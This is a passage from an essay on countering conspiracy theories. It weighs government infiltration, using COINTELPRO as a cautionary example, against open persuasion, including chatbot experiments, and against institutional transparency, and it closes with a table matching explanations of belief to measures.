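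His most damaging point is that the plan undermines itself. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that large government plots are unlikely because secrets soon come out in open societies. If so, the infiltration would come out too, and its targets would learn that officials really had conspired against them. Infiltration might also discredit honest doubters. If ten members of a forum question a theory and the others suspect that five of them are agents, the others will find it easier to ignore all ten.

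Coady's main historical example is COINTELPRO, an FBI programme that every president from Eisenhower to Nixon authorised. It infiltrated and discredited left-wing organisations, including civil rights groups, and tried to drive Martin Luther King to suicide. Activists, rather than the press or any official watchdog, uncovered it by burgling an FBI office and taking the documents.

In a 2014 book, Sunstein described infiltration as only one possible response to conspiracy theories, alongside banning or taxing them, and said it must respect domestic law. But Coady sees no reason to believe it would. Bans could also silence people who suspect a programme like COINTELPRO. Coady compares conspiracy theories with scientific ones, and thinks it is worth tolerating false ones to get true ones.

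Secrecy also seems unnecessary, since participants in the chatbot experiments still changed their minds when they knew that the model would try to persuade them. The average effect of 0.16 cited earlier comes from Lukasz Stasielowicz's review *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, which pooled 27,996 participants. Fact-checks that addressed people's specific beliefs could have an effect above 0.3. These figures are uncertain because 82% of the studies had a high risk of bias and few followed people for long.

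Open campaigns can also misfire. *Fighting fire with fire* tried to protect people from conspiracy theories about COVID-19 vaccines by describing a plausible conspiracy behind those theories. Belief in the vaccine theories did not differ significantly between groups, but people became more inclined to believe in the second conspiracy.

### Institutions that deserve trust

If believers distrust experts because institutions have deceived them, the obvious remedy is to change the institutions. In the earlier Bayes' theorem example, a woman gave a conspiracy a probability of 0.1, and an expert denial barely changed her estimate because she expected experts to deny the conspiracy whether or not it was real. If reforms convinced her that experts would deny a real conspiracy only half the time, while still nearly always denying a false one, the same denial should lower her estimate to about 0.05.

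Institutions can earn some trust by admitting what they do not know. Across five studies with 2,034 participants, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, found that people trusted scientists more when they saw them as intellectually humble. But promoters of conspiracy theories can also appear humble, as Harris notes, so appearances alone are a poor guide. A campaign that made a dishonest agency look humble would do harm by attracting undeserved trust.

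Letting outsiders check is harder to fake. Meehan describes a 1986 law that required American companies to report their toxic waste in a public database. Journalists and environmental groups used it to name the worst polluters, so the public no longer had to take the companies' word. A hospital could likewise publish its record of mistakes, including mistakes like the one it hid from Dana's family.

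Openness has drawbacks. Meehan warns that transparency can turn into surveillance, and amateurs can misread raw figures, as the mask sceptics did. Hostile promoters can also quote any admission. The hospital should still admit its mistake, because Dana would have good reason to distrust it if it didn't, whatever she then decided about the vaccine.

### Matching measures to explanations

The table lists the measures that follow most naturally from each explanation, but they can be combined. For example, Levy's view that believers respond sensibly to polluted surroundings supports improving both institutions and sources.

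| Explanation | Measure it recommends | Evidence for the measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice | Self-affirmation, humility training and lessons in critical thinking | Small or no gains in humility; critical-thinking lessons have lowered conspiracy belief, but few studies check whether this lasts | Those who most need training avoid it, and accusations may make them worse |
| Motive | More security, control and self-worth | Mixed results from brief exercises; little evidence on lasting improvements in people's lives | Slow and expensive, and the belief may outlast the need |
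| Mistrust | Institutions that admit mistakes and let outsiders check them | People trust scientists more if they seem humble; the effect on conspiracy belief is unclear | A show of openness may win trust that an institution does not deserve |
| Partisanship | Corrections from a source with no party ties, and humbler political discussion | Chatbots lowered Republicans' belief in fraud in the 2020 election; nudges made online posts humbler | Believers may come to see the source as biased |
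| Bad sources | Better information that answers people's specific beliefs, and less exposure to unreliable promoters | Tailored fact-checks do better than average; the evidence for reducing exposure is indirect | Bans may suppress true allegations, and secret measures may confirm suspicion |
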